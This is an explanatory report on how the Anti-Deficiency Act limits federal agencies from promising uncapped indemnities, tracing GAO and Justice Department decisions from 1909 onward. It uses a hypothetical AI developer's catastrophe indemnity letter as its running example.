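# Anti-Deficiency Act limits on open-ended federal indemnity promises

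## The federal spending rule and the terms it uses

The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids United States federal officials to spend, or promise to spend, money that Congress has not provided. Congress passed the first version in 1870, and the main provision is now section 1341 of title 31 of the United States Code. The Act applies even to ordinary purchases, such as a telephone system, and it is the legal reason much of the government closes when annual funding lapses. It also limits the government's power to grant an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses or its liability to others. Companies ask for indemnities when they cannot get private insurance for the worst outcome of their work.

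Suppose that a federal agency wants an AI developer to run a powerful model on government work, and the developer fears lawsuits that could bankrupt it. The head of the agency signs a letter promising that if the model causes a catastrophe, the United States will pay whatever the developer owes to the victims. Two years later the catastrophe happens, and the developer owes $80 billion. Almost certainly, no one could collect on the letter alone, and the reasons begin with how federal money leaves the Treasury.

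### The constitutional rule and the two statutes

The Appropriations Clause of the Constitution (Article I, section 9) allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law." An appropriation is a law that permits officials to draw money from the Treasury for a stated purpose, usually in a fixed amount and for a fixed period. Unlike a family that signs a thirty-year mortgage on the assumption that its income will continue, an agency cannot sign a contract on the assumption that Congress will keep funding it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress that audits federal spending, makes this comparison in *Availability of Appropriations*, a chapter of its treatise on federal spending.

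The Clause by itself governs only payments, so an official could obey it and still sign contracts for ten times the money available, leaving Congress to deal with the bills. The Anti-Deficiency Act also restricts promises to pay, through two prohibitions. Under section 1341(a)(1)(A), no officer or employee may approve or carry out any spending or commitment "exceeding an amount available in an appropriation or fund." Under section 1341(a)(1)(B), none may involve the government in a contract or obligation to pay money "before an appropriation is made unless authorized by law." GAO points out that an agency violates both if it covers this year's shortfall by committing next year's money before Congress has voted it, because the agency has exceeded one appropriation and committed money from another that doesn't yet exist.

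The last four words of paragraph (B), "unless authorized by law," matter most for indemnities, because they let Congress permit by statute what the Act otherwise forbids. Until 2019 the exception appeared only in (B), although GAO read it into both paragraphs. Congress added a general exception at the start of the subsection in January 2019, in a law guaranteeing back pay to employees furloughed during a shutdown. The current U.S. Code, in *Title 31—Money and Finance*, opens the prohibitions with "Except as specified in this subchapter or any other provision of law," so older court opinions and treatises quote a shorter text.

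A companion statute, the Adequacy of Appropriations Act, limits contracts in much the same way. It allows a federal contract or purchase only if a law authorizes it or if it falls "under an appropriation adequate to its fulfillment." Congress reenacted the statute in 2011, moving it from 41 U.S.C. 11 to 41 U.S.C. 6301. Under an exception, the armed forces and the Coast Guard may buy fuel, food, clothing, medical supplies and a few other necessities without adequate funds, up to the needs of the current year. A contract that was within the appropriation when signed satisfies this statute, but it can still lead to a violation of the Anti-Deficiency Act if its cost later rises past the money available.

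### How a promise becomes an obligation

Both paragraphs of section 1341 depend on the meaning of "obligation." GAO has never settled on one definition for every transaction, but its *Obligation of Appropriations* (2006) gives a working definition. An obligation is a definite commitment that creates a legal liability of the government to pay, or a legal duty that could mature into such a liability through events beyond the government's control. The chapter gives the example of a shopper who pays cash at the counter, incurring and discharging the debt at the same moment. By contrast, a patient who lets a dentist treat a toothache owes the dentist from then on, even if neither mentioned money and the bill comes later. Most federal spending is like the dental visit, in that the government incurs the obligation before it pays.

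A 1955 GAO decision on a telephone order shows a simple application of the rule. An agency accepted a company's offer to install automatic telephone equipment for $40,000. The relevant appropriation had an unobligated balance, the amount left after subtracting all existing commitments, of $20,000. Accepting the offer created a binding contract that exceeded this balance by $20,000, so the agency violated the Act at that moment, before the company had installed any equipment or sent a bill. Leaving the order out of the accounts would not have prevented the violation, because the contract creates the obligation and the bookkeeping entry is only evidence of it.

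It is harder to tell when an obligation arises if the government's duty depends on what other people do next. The Corporation for National and Community Service, which runs the AmeriCorps volunteer program, gave grants that let state commissions enroll a set number of participants, who each earned an education award for finishing a term of service. The Corporation argued that it had no obligation until people enrolled, since it could change a grant's terms or suspend enrollment before then. GAO disagreed in 2003, concluding that the obligation arose when the Corporation signed a grant, because the grantees and participants could then create a debt without any further decision by the Corporation. GAO reasoned that the power to amend or cancel an agreement did not prevent it from being an obligation. Otherwise almost no government contract would count as one, since most let the government terminate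 for convenience.

By contrast, an Air Force contract for mobile generators, which GAO considered in 1967, let the government control whether its debt would grow. The contract set a minimum and a maximum quantity, and the Air Force had to buy only the minimum. It therefore needed to set aside money only for the minimum at signing, and could order more later if it had the funds on the day of each order.

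The AI developer's letter gives the government no such control. Whether the promise costs anything depends on the model, the developer, the victims and the courts. The letter is a harder case than the AmeriCorps grants in one respect, because nothing may ever fall due, and GAO treats such contingent liabilities separately from debts that only await their payment date. The bigger difficulty is that the letter sets no maximum. An agency that does not know exactly what a commitment will cost must record an estimate and correct it as better information arrives, and it breaks the Act if the corrected figure exceeds the money available. AmeriCorps could base its estimate on a fixed number of places, but nobody can compare an unlimited promise with an unobligated balance. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, has long ruled that such promises violate the Act unless a statute authorizes them.

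Even if an agency sets money aside, that money may no longer be available when a claim comes due. According to GAO's *Budget Glossary* (2005), money that an agency has obligated from a fixed-period appropriation remains available to pay those obligations for five fiscal years after the period ends. The account then closes and any remaining balance lapses. An agency that reserved part of its fiscal 2027 appropriation for the developer could use that money until the end of fiscal 2032, but could not use it to pay a claim that came due in 2035.

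### The abuse Congress wanted to stop

After the Civil War, agencies commonly made commitments beyond their appropriations or ahead of them. In the worst cases, GAO recounts, an agency would spend its whole annual appropriation in the first few months, keep ordering goods and services, and then ask Congress for more money. Because suppliers had already filled the orders, they had a moral and sometimes a legal right to payment, and Congress felt it had no choice but to pay.

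Appropriations lawyers call the result a coercive deficiency, meaning a commitment made without funds that leaves Congress little practical choice but to cover it. Congress can formally refuse, but the official who signed has in effect already made the decision. To prevent this, the 1870 statute barred spending above the amount appropriated. Amendments in 1905 and 1906 added specific prohibitions on obligations and required agencies to spread certain appropriations across the year.

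The pattern continued. Around November 1975 the Army discovered that it had overcommitted four procurement accounts by more than $160 million in total, and it stopped payments to some 900 contractors because it had to. It asked GAO whether it could use current appropriations to pay the old debts. GAO said it could not, so the contractors could not all be paid unless Congress appropriated more money.

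Even a legally invalid promise can produce this kind of pressure. In *The Anti-Deficiency Act Implications of Consent by Government Employees* (2012), the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose opinions guide the executive branch, considered indemnity clauses that no court would enforce. OLC reasoned that a contract containing such a clause could still create a moral obligation for Congress to appropriate money, which the Act exists to prevent. The AI letter could create the same obligation. After a disaster on the scale of $80 billion, Congress could lawfully refuse to pay, but refusing would be very hard. Members would face uncompensated victims and a company that took on federal work because a senior official had signed a promise.

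### Who decides what the Act means

GAO publishes the treatise most people in the field start from, and it issues formal decisions on particular transactions. *GAO's role in appropriations oversight* (2025), by Pasachoff, Schulman and Superable, examined the 126 decisions in which GAO judged the conduct of the executive branch between January 2013 and January 2025. Congress had requested 62 of them. The agencies themselves had requested 52, despite the risk of criticism from another branch. Their officials had a personal reason to ask, because federal employees who certify payments may have to repay improper ones personally. The Office of Legal Counsel (1991) recounted the Comptroller General's position that these employees become liable automatically when a loss occurs, though GAO may grant relief. A favorable GAO decision binds GAO when it later settles the accounts, so an official who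 obtains one in advance is safe from a GAO demand for repayment.

The branches dispute whether GAO's decisions bind anyone else. An older statement of GAO procedures described them as "conclusive on the executive branch" but left agencies to carry them out. OLC regards them as advisory, and executive agencies ordinarily treat OLC's formal opinions as binding. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which runs the budget process for the President, agrees with OLC. Its general counsel, Mark Paoletta, told agencies in November 2019 that they need not follow GAO's findings, as Government Executive reported in *White House Tells Agencies They Can Ignore Legal Decisions on Spending Violations* (2019). OMB went further in *Section 145—Requirements for Reporting Antideficiency Act Violations* (2025), part of its standing budget instructions, which told agencies to stop asking GAO for decisions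 on appropriations and to consult their own lawyers and OMB instead. Such requests led to 52 of the 126 decisions that Pasachoff and her colleagues counted, and they will end if agencies comply.

GAO cannot force an agency to act. According to its *Antideficiency Act* page, if GAO finds a violation and the agency does not report it within a reasonable time, GAO notifies Congress itself and notes that the agency has not reported it. The agency and the Justice Department are responsible for penalties, which range from a reprimand to prison.

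OLC and GAO have disagreed about the Act's reach. OLC concluded that an agency that spends money in breach of a statutory ban violates the Act only if the ban appears in the appropriations act that supplied the money. In *B-317450, Antideficiency Act* (2009), GAO rejected that reading as too narrow. But the offices are not split on open-ended indemnities. OMB's list of common violations includes signing a contract with an "open-ended indemnification" clause, and it gives the amount of the violation as "Indeterminate." OLC also concluded in 2012 that agreeing to such a clause violates the Act. A developer would therefore find little disagreement among the offices to exploit over its letter.

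Neither GAO nor OLC can bind a judge. Most disputes about appropriations never reach court because, as Pasachoff and her colleagues explain, there is often nobody with the kind of injury that entitles a person to sue when an agency spends money on the wrong thing. A developer with an unpaid indemnity would have such an injury, a loss of $80 billion, and a document to sue on. It would sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large contract claims against the United States. Appeals go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit and then, if the justices agree to hear the case, to the Supreme Court. These courts decide whether a private party gets paid, which is a separate question from whether an official broke the Act. They do give weight to GAO's work. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court cited the Comptroller General's rulings when it declined to find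 an implied promise of indemnity.

### What Congress can waive

The Anti-Deficiency Act is an ordinary statute, so Congress can override it with another, and has done so when the Act got in the way of sensible contracts. In the early 1960s the Air Force signed a three-year contract for servicing government aircraft on Wake Island, in the Pacific, although it had only a one-year appropriation. It argued that it owed nothing until it ordered work. GAO replied in 1962 that aircraft using the field would need the service automatically, so the contract in effect committed money for years that Congress had not yet funded. GAO suggested annual contracts with renewal options or, if those would not work, asking Congress for authority to sign longer ones. GAO's treatise records that this authority was "subsequently sought and granted."

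Contract authority is statutory power to make binding commitments before Congress has appropriated the money to pay them. GAO (2005) lists it beside appropriations as a separate form of budget authority. Contract authority satisfies the words "authorized by law," so the official who signs commits no violation and the government owes a real debt. But it does not provide the money to pay that debt. The Appropriations Clause, which Congress cannot repeal by statute, still requires an appropriation that covers it. Congress can vote one afterwards or may already have enacted one, such as a permanent indefinite appropriation, which supplies whatever amount proves necessary without an annual vote.

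Officials can violate the Anti-Deficiency Act even when Congress has clearly approved a guarantee. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized up to $10 billion in loan guarantees for airlines and created a board to grant them. The money to back the guarantees would become available only when the President sent Congress a request designating the amount as an emergency requirement. OMB released funds to the board, and the board committed them, before the President had sent any such request. GAO concluded in 2002 that both OMB and the board had violated the Act. Unlike the AI developer's letter, the airline program had a statute, a named purpose and a dollar ceiling.

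## Why an uncapped indemnity breaks the rule

Unlike the board that guaranteed the airline loans, the official who signs the AI developer's letter does not know the maximum amount being committed. Without a statute authorizing the promise, that is enough to violate the Anti-Deficiency Act. GAO explained why most fully in its 1983 decision *Assumption by Government of Contractor Liability to Third Persons*, which concerned a standard clause in federal contracts.

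GAO reasons that an uncapped indemnity commits the government from the day it is signed, because an accident or a lawsuit can create a debt that no official is free to refuse. Nobody can know at signing how large that debt might be. GAO asked who could set a maximum price on a human life or predict what a court would award for a serious injury. Since nobody can say whether Congress has appropriated enough, GAO treats the promise as exceeding the appropriation. For the same reason, the promise also violates the companion Adequacy of Appropriations Act.

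The last step goes slightly beyond the statute's wording. Section 1341 forbids an obligation "exceeding" the amount available, and an unlimited promise may end up costing nothing. GAO reasons that officials must be able to obey the Act on the day they sign, and that they can't do so with an unlimited promise, however careful they are. The rule is therefore a precaution, and it bars some promises that would have proved affordable because officials can't identify them in advance.

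### Decisions from 1909 to 1981

The rule predates GAO. In 1909 the Secretary of Commerce and Labor asked whether his department could indemnify a railroad for accidents involving government employees who rode velocipedes, small rider-propelled rail cars, along its tracks. A Treasury ruling, which GAO quoted in 1983, refused permission because no officer could promise an "indefinite and uncertain sum" that might exceed the appropriation and was "wholly dependent upon the happening of some contingency." The ruling applied even though the accidents were unlikely to cause losses the department couldn't cover, because the contract's terms did not fix the amount.

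In 1937 the Comptroller General applied the rule to a contract that the Interior Department had already signed. The Southern Pacific Company had licensed the department to lay telephone and telegraph wires on its land in New Mexico, and the department had agreed to indemnify the company against any resulting liability. The Comptroller General held the provision void and found that the contracting officer had exceeded his authority. GAO reached the same conclusion in 1955 about an unlimited indemnity in a lease signed by the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for other agencies.

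In some early decisions, including the one from 1937, the Comptroller General also supported the ban by citing the United States' immunity from suits over its employees' negligence. That reason no longer holds, because Congress waived much of the immunity in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. GAO tells readers of its treatise to disregard those passages, but the objection to unlimited amounts never depended on them.

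A decision from April 1981 shows how strictly GAO applied the rule. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had agreed to reimburse flood-insurance agents for court judgments against them, but only where the United States was legally responsible for the injury and the agent had not contributed to it. GAO accepted that the agreement created no new liability for the government, but still held it void. Reimbursing an agent is a different payment from compensating a victim, and the agency had no appropriation for it.

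Negotiators have tried to avoid the problem by making payment conditional on a future appropriation. In 1980 the State Department was negotiating with Australia on behalf of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which wanted to seed hurricanes off the Australian coast as part of its research into weakening them. Almost all the suitable storms would die out far from land, and it would be hard to prove that seeding had caused any later damage, but Australia wanted the United States to indemnify it for all damages. The State Department knew that this would violate the Act, so it asked GAO about several weaker promises. In one, the United States would pay a percentage of the damages, without limit, if Congress appropriated money to do so. Another added a maximum amount.

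In GAO's *Project Stormfury* (1980), the Comptroller General conceded that a promise to pay only if Congress later appropriates the money does not violate the letter of the Act, because the government owes nothing until Congress acts. He objected that such a promise violates the Act's spirit, because Congress would be morally committed to pay after a disaster. Congress would have even less freedom than usual to refuse because the claimant would be a foreign government. The Act was meant to prevent this kind of pressure, called a coercive deficiency. He had the same objection to a capped version, which also depended on a later appropriation. NOAA's general authority to run international programs did not resolve the objection. GAO left open the possibility that Congress could grant contract authority or that NOAA could help pay for private insurance.

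If the AI developer's letter said "subject to appropriation," the official who signed it might break no law, but the developer would lose the legal right it wanted because it would have no debt to sue on. GAO's remaining objection, about pressure on Congress, is a reasonable policy argument, but it would be much harder to punish an official for violating the spirit of a statute.

### The standard contract clause

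Despite these rulings, the government's standard contract wording still included an unlimited indemnity in the early 1980s. The Federal Procurement Regulations, which then governed civilian agencies' purchasing, contained a clause called "Insurance—Liability to Third Persons." Agencies could use it in cost-reimbursement contracts, in which the government pays the contractor's allowable costs instead of a fixed price. The clause entitled the contractor to reimbursement for liabilities to third persons for death, injury or property damage that insurance did not cover, "whether or not caused by the negligence of the Contractor."

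Contracts of this type normally limit the government's total bill through a "Limitation of Cost" or "Limitation of Funds" clause. The indemnity applied "without regard to and as an exception to" those limits, which removed the one provision that might have kept it within the Anti-Deficiency Act. Defense Department regulations provided for the same clause.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) suspected that the clause was illegal and asked GAO. In *Assumption by Government of Contractor Liability to Third Persons* (May 1982), the Acting Comptroller General agreed, because the clause committed federal funds to liabilities that were undetermined at signing and might exceed the appropriation, and GAO knew of no statute that authorized it. GAO proposed replacement wording that would limit payment to the appropriations available when a loss occurred and state that Congress had not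 promised to make up any shortfall. It also sent the decision to the officials responsible for procurement rules at the Defense Department, GSA and OMB, and told OMB that the draft of the new Federal Acquisition Regulation contained a similar clause. HHS later adopted its own limit in *Bonds and Insurance*, a contracting rule that keeps reimbursement for third-party claims within the contract's cost or funds limit.

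The Public Contract Law Section of the American Bar Association (ABA) asked GAO to reconsider the 1982 decision, complaining that it had a "de-stabilizing effect" on a long-accepted division of risk. GAO does not usually issue decisions at the request of private groups, but it made an exception because the ABA section represented the views of many people who did business with the government. GAO replied with the 1983 decision discussed at the start of this section of the report. Lawyers usually cite it as 62 Comp. Gen. 361, its place in the published volumes of Comptroller General decisions.

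The lawyers first argued that GAO was upsetting forty years of practice, since the Comptroller General had specifically approved this type of clause in 1943. The Maritime Commission was then requiring contractors who tested the seaworthiness of its ships to carry liability insurance, and it reimbursed their premiums. It asked whether it could indemnify the contractors itself instead. The Comptroller General said yes, as long as the Commission paid no more than the existing policies would have covered, and only to the extent that appropriations were available. GAO replied in 1983 that the standard clause had neither limit. That reply is convincing about the precedent, but the 1943 decision is a poor guide for either side because, as the Claims Court later noted, it never mentions the Anti-Deficiency Act.

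The lawyers also cited other decisions that seemed to conflict with the 1982 ruling. Two, from 1941, concerned contractors who had leased equipment to the government. In one, the government's negligence had damaged heavy equipment, and in the other the contractor's employees were at fault. GAO pointed out that neither case involved a third party. Even if the equipment had been destroyed, the government could have owed no more than its value. The lawyers also relied on a 1980 decision about electric utilities, which did approve an uncapped indemnity, but GAO called it a very limited exception.

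The lawyers knew of the decisions against undetermined liabilities but called them "unrelated" to the clause. They said procurement agencies had used the clause for years in full awareness of those decisions, and that until 1982 nobody had reason to expect the two lines of authority to "intersect and clash." GAO answered that there was only one line, since apart from the 1980 utility case, no accounting officer of the government had ever approved an open-ended indemnity without a statute. The lawyers had a fair complaint, because a contractor could reasonably expect a clause printed in the government's own regulations to be lawful. But that complaint bears on who should suffer the loss when the clause fails, and it doesn't make the cost of the promise any easier to know.

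The lawyers also denied that the clause violated the Act on its face. They pointed out that regulations told contracting officers to follow the law and that each agency had accounting controls to prevent overspending. GAO observed that people do not always follow regulations and controls. Its stronger argument was that even a conscientious officer could not apply them to this clause, because an accounting control compares a proposed commitment with the balance in an account, and the clause set no amount to compare.

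Finally, the lawyers attacked GAO's replacement wording as a "naked promise." It limited payment to whatever was left in the appropriation, so a contractor injured late in the year might find the account empty. GAO agreed and added that the wording could also be disastrous for the agency. A large claim early in the year might consume the remaining balance and stop the program that Congress had funded. GAO therefore announced a tentative policy that went beyond the Act: agencies should use open-ended indemnities only with statutory authority, even if they had rewritten the clause to avoid a violation. By 1991 GAO was calling this policy "our current view."

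### The exception for utilities

GAO had approved the one uncapped indemnity in September 1980, five months after it objected to the Australian proposal. Its decision, *Government indemnification of public utilities against loss* (1980), concerned the electricity that GSA buys for federal buildings. Utilities were increasingly asking for a clause that made the customer responsible, with no limit on the amount, for injury or damage the power caused after it left the company's lines, unless the company had been negligent.

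The utilities said that their tariffs, the rates and terms filed with state regulators, required the clause. The Supreme Court had held several times that such a tariff could not stop the federal government from negotiating a contract without it, but those rulings were little use to GSA if the only utility in the area refused to negotiate. The utilities also rejected the wording that limits payment to available appropriations, because it gave no real assurance that they would be covered after a large injury award. GSA offered another compromise, under which the government would accept no liability beyond what it already had under the Federal Tort Claims Act. GAO did not object, but noted that this would not reimburse a utility if the victim sued the utility instead of the government.

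GAO decided that blocking the contract would require an "overly technical and literal reading" of the Act. The government needed electricity and had no other practical source. The clause applied to every customer of the same class, and the government could take part in the proceedings that set the tariff. Agencies had been buying power on these terms for years, and GAO considered the risk of liability remote. It still told GSA to inform Congress, because a claim could exceed the available appropriations.

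These reasons explain why a refusal would have been awkward, but they do not resolve GAO's objection in every other case, which was that the government's liability had no maximum. A monopoly supplier and a uniform tariff do not set one, and neither does a low probability of loss, as GAO had recognized with the Australian storms. The decision is best read as a concession to necessity. In *Hercules*, the Supreme Court later surveyed the rulings and called this decision the "one peculiar exception."

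GAO began to narrow the exception within months. In January 1981 it considered agreements between the Architect of the Capitol, who maintains the buildings of Congress, and the Potomac Electric Power Company (PEPCO). PEPCO would test equipment in government buildings and install a device to monitor electricity use for conservation, and it wanted an indemnity like the one in the GSA case. GAO refused to allow the indemnity because government employees could do the testing and monitoring themselves. More important, in GAO's view, the Architect had not been receiving these services before and so had never accepted the liability that came with them. GSA, by contrast, had only moved an existing liability from a tariff into a cheaper contract.

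In 1983 GAO told the ABA lawyers that the Comptroller General had "carefully pointed out" that the 1980 utility decision was not to serve as a precedent. The decision contains no such warning. GAO narrowed it afterwards, and the 1983 account made the rule look more consistent than it was.

The Park Police raised the exception again in 1991. They had agreements with police forces in Virginia and Maryland whose officers could, on request, act as special police in national parks. The two states had identical laws requiring such agreements to include mutual indemnities for injury and property damage arising from policing outside an officer's home jurisdiction, and they would not sign without them. An Interior Department lawyer knew of no claims over this kind of assistance. The visiting officers already counted as federal employees under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but their local governments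 might still be liable.

The Park Police could therefore show a remote risk, a partner that would not negotiate and a requirement that did not single out the United States. In GAO's *U.S. Park Police Indemnification Agreement* (1991), the Comptroller General still found that the clause violated the Act, because nobody could know at signing how much an injury would cost. He did not extend the utility exception, and told the Park Police to ask Congress for approval. Because the agreements were important for law enforcement, GAO would not object to their use in the meantime if they limited payment to available appropriations, which kept them within the letter of the Act.

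In *Federal Aviation Administration Negotiations with Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (1995), the Comptroller General advised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) not to accept an open-ended indemnity, even though Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which demanded it, was the only electricity provider in the area. The FAA was building a radar station at Rainbow Ridge, a remote site near Eureka, California, and needed a connection to a PG&E power line seven miles away. PG&E demanded an indemnity for all loss connected with the work, however caused, except to the extent of the company's own active negligence or willful misconduct. PG&E wanted the clause as part of a rate negotiated individually for this site, outside any general tariff, so it would discriminate against the FAA. Under PG&E's general contract with GSA, by contrast, the government was not liable for damage caused by the company's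 facilities.

If no other company has a model that can do the work, the AI developer might argue that it, too, is the only possible supplier. After the PG&E decision, being the only supplier would not be enough, because the developer sets its own terms, no regulator has approved them in a public proceeding, and it would be asking the government for protection that its ordinary customers do not get.

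### Whether a remote contingency is an obligation

All of this assumes that an indemnity is an obligation when an official signs it. That is harder to defend because GAO accepts in its own treatise that the liability is too indefinite at signing for the agency to record as an obligation, and that it becomes recordable only when some event outside the government's control occurs. If the accounts show no obligation on the day of signing, it is fair to ask how the official can have exceeded an appropriation that day.

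O'Connell (2014), in *Contractual Indemnification by the Federal Government*, a student paper from Seton Hall law school, used this to argue against the whole line of decisions. The Act restricts "expenditures" and "obligations." An indemnity is not an expenditure, because the government pays nothing at signing. O'Connell argued that it is not an obligation either, since GAO defines an obligation as a "definite commitment." A loan payment due next year fits that definition because the debt already exists, whereas an indemnity may never result in a debt. Federal budgeting often draws the same distinction. Budget Counsel's *Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law* notes that the government does not normally set aside budget authority in advance for contingent liabilities such as undecided claims.

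Johns-Manville, which had sold products containing asbestos during World War II, argued that the government had implicitly agreed to indemnify it. The Claims Court, which then heard contract claims against the United States, rejected that argument in 1987. In a passage that GAO quotes, the court reasoned that agreements creating contingent liabilities obligate funds "just as much as do agreements creating definite or certain liabilities." The contingency did not reduce an indemnity's effect on appropriations enough to exempt it from the Act.

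This does not fully answer O'Connell's objection. The court was right that an indemnity can drain an appropriation as thoroughly as a purchase order, which is a reason to want the Act to cover indemnities. But O'Connell's objection is that the word "obligation" does not cover them. The passage also has less authority than its frequent citation suggests. In *Johns-Manville Corp. v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit vacated the Claims Court's later decision on the merits without deciding which side was right. A Justice Department brief to the Supreme Court lists the 1987 opinion as vacated by that ruling. GAO's treatise and OLC's 2012 opinion both cite the 1987 opinion without mentioning the 1988 ruling.

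The definition and the statute provide better answers. O'Connell left out the second half of GAO's definition, which covers duties that could later mature into a liability, although GAO was already using similar language in 1963. Because of that second half, the AmeriCorps grants were obligations before anyone had enrolled. The definition doesn't fit an indemnity perfectly, because it refers to actions by "the other party" and many accidents are nobody's deliberate action. But the duty exists from the day of signing, and only its cost is uncertain.

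O'Connell's argument depends on the meaning of "expenditure" and "obligation," but paragraph (B) separately forbids officials to involve the government in a "contract" for the payment of money before Congress has appropriated it. A signed indemnity is a contract and concerns the payment of money, so paragraph (B) could apply at signing even if no obligation arises until the accident.

The most persuasive reply, though, is that the Act regulates what officials do, and here they act only when they sign the AI developer's letter. Suppose that signing created no obligation, and that one arose only two years later, when the model caused its catastrophe. No federal official would have made or authorized anything on that later day, so the Act would have no one to restrain. An agency could then commit the government to any sum, even $80 billion, by making payment depend on an outside event, although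 the Act forbids a telephone order that is $20,000 over budget.

This also explains how GAO can treat the indemnity as a violation without requiring the agency to record it in its accounts. The agency has no usable estimate to record for an unlimited indemnity. GAO admits that its approach creates practical problems. It wants agencies to recognize contingent liabilities and, in the decisions that address the point, has recommended that they obligate or reserve enough money to cover them, which could tie up an agency's entire appropriation if the risk is very large. GAO has sometimes excused agencies from reserving money for a remote risk when the promise had a maximum, but it has accepted remoteness as an excuse for having no maximum only in the case of the utilities.

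O'Connell proposed a looser test that would let an agency give an unlimited indemnity if it was reasonably necessary to accomplish what Congress had funded. GAO already uses a similar test, but only to decide whether an appropriation covers the type of expense. The promise must also fit within the amount appropriated. O'Connell's proposal would drop that second requirement for reasonably necessary indemnities. The developer's letter might well qualify, since the agency could say that it needed the model and could not get it otherwise. O'Connell considered a change in the law highly unlikely after so many contrary decisions, and thought it might even do harm.

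### The Justice Department's agreement

OLC adopted GAO's position in 1984, when it advised the Bureau of Prisons about indemnifying contractors. It recognized the Comptroller General's long series of rulings against any "indefinite, indeterminate, or potentially unlimited liability" and concluded that indemnity agreements must cap the amount.

In 2012 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded that an uncapped indemnity violates the Act even though no court will enforce it. GAO reasons that an indemnity commits the government at signing, but an unenforceable promise does not seem to commit anyone, so an official might argue that there was no obligation and therefore no violation. OLC answered that, if this were right, nobody could violate the Act by making such a promise. Congress had required agencies to report violations and had set penalties for the officials responsible, and these provisions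 would make no sense if a promise's illegality meant that no violation had occurred.

OLC limited its conclusion to officials with authority to make contracts for the government. An employee without that authority cannot create an obligation, so agreeing to an unlimited indemnity is unauthorized but does not violate the Act. This distinction does not help the AI developer, because the promise is unenforceable whoever signs it. The head of an agency has the authority, so signing the letter violates the Act even though the government will never owe anything under it. OLC found that some agencies already took this view. GAO's compilations covering seven years of reports include open-ended indemnity clauses that agencies had listed among their own violations.

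## Limited promises an agency can make without a new statute

An agency that cannot lawfully sign the AI developer's letter can still make a more limited promise. Since the 1940s, GAO has approved indemnities for ship trials, leased aircraft, rented buses and the Winter Olympics without requiring a new statute, because in each case the agency could keep its liability within the money it already had.

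### The purpose test

Before an agency estimates what an indemnity might cost, it has to determine whether its appropriation covers that kind of expense. It can spend appropriated money on an indemnity only if a statute expressly allows it or if the indemnity is a necessary expense of something the appropriation pays for. To decide whether an expense is necessary, GAO asks whether it is reasonably related to an authorized purpose, and usually gives the agency broad discretion in making that judgment.

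The FAA's promise to pay for damage to hired aircraft passed the necessary-expense test in 1963. The FAA had an appropriation expressly for hiring aircraft, and GAO accepted that paying for damage was part of the cost of hiring them. In 1984 GAO approved all but one of the indemnities in the Navy's charters of prepositioning ships, which store military equipment close to where forces might need it. But in 1958 GAO rejected an agency's promise to indemnify a private training facility, because the statute that let the agency arrange the training did not make the indemnity a necessary expense. NOAA's plan to indemnify Australia also failed the test, because its general power to run international programs did not cover the indemnity.

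The approved indemnities were nearly part of the price of something Congress had told the agency to buy or rent. An AI developer could make the same argument if Congress had funded the purchase of AI services and the developer would not sell them without an indemnity. The amount of the indemnity would be a harder problem for the developer.

### A known maximum, with money set aside

An agency is safest if it caps the indemnity and keeps enough money to pay the maximum. In 1983 GAO said it had never objected to an indemnity that met both conditions.

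Sometimes the value of the property at risk limits the government's liability. In 1968 the government rented buses to take draft registrants to their physical examinations and induction. The bus companies' standard tariff made the customer pay for any damage passengers did to the buses. GAO had no objection, because the government could never owe more than the buses were worth. Under the FAA's aircraft lease, the maximum liability was likewise the aircraft's market value. By accepting the risk, the FAA avoided reimbursing the owner for "hull insurance" and got a lower rent.

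Liability for injuries to other people has no natural ceiling. For the Maritime Commission's 1943 ship trials, the ceiling came from the limits of the insurance policies that the indemnity replaced. An agency can also write a dollar limit into the contract. If the liability would otherwise be unlimited, GAO accepts that limit only when the agency also sets aside money to cover it.

An agency can set the money aside by recording the maximum as an obligation or by making an administrative reservation, which keeps the money unspent without recording a legal debt. GAO concedes that its decisions have not fully explored the requirement to set money aside. In 1963 it excused the FAA from this requirement because the agency could pay from appropriations that did not expire, but GAO overruled that part of the decision in 1975.

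GAO then made an exception for a very remote risk. The Farmers Home Administration, a federal lender, had lost some borrowers' promissory notes in Colorado. State law required either the canceled note or some substitute protection before an official would release the deed of trust that secured the loan. In 1979 GAO allowed an indemnity up to the original principal and advised the lender to reserve funds. A year later it reconsidered, could not foresee any situation in which the government would have to pay, and dropped that advice.

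An agency may also avoid the amount problem if it controls whether the liability arises. Some of the Navy's ship-charter indemnities were acceptable because the Navy could avoid liability through separate actions of its own. The Air Force's generator contract similarly let the government decide whether to incur the cost.

An AI developer could rely on a capped promise, but the promise would be small because the agency would normally have to set aside the full amount. A $50 million promise would leave $50 million idle, and covering an $80 billion loss would require setting aside $80 billion. Money reserved from an annual appropriation would also lapse eventually, even if the risk remained.

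### Paying only from what is left

Some risks have a maximum loss too large for an agency to reserve funds against. GAO addressed such risks in a 1975 decision (54 Comp. Gen. 824) about contractors who used their own property to perform government contracts. GAO allowed the government to assume the risk of loss for property used only on government work, if the agency judged this to be in the government's interest. It did not allow the government to cover property used only for the contractor's other customers. If a contractor had so little commercial work that the government was in effect paying the whole insurance premium, the government could assume the entire risk.

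Any such indemnity agreement had to contain the two-part wording that GAO later proposed for the standard contract clause. The wording limits payment to the appropriations available at the time of the loss and states that the agreement does not promise that Congress will cover a shortfall. The agency does not need to reserve funds, because its maximum liability falls as it spends its appropriation. GAO considers the clause enough to keep an otherwise unlimited indemnity from violating the Anti-Deficiency Act.

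The 1975 clause draws on money that Congress has already provided, unlike the "subject to appropriation" wording that GAO disliked in the Australian negotiations. In 1983 the Claims Court accepted the basic principle in a case brought by Amtrak, the passenger railroad. It found no violation in an indemnity agreement with the Federal Railroad Administration that limited liability to the amount of the appropriation.

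Agencies can either use the 1975 clause or set money aside. In 1981 GAO reviewed a plan under which GSA would buy data-processing equipment in monthly installments and pay the full price of anything lost or damaged before the final payment. GAO told GSA either to add the clause or to obligate enough money to cover the possible loss.

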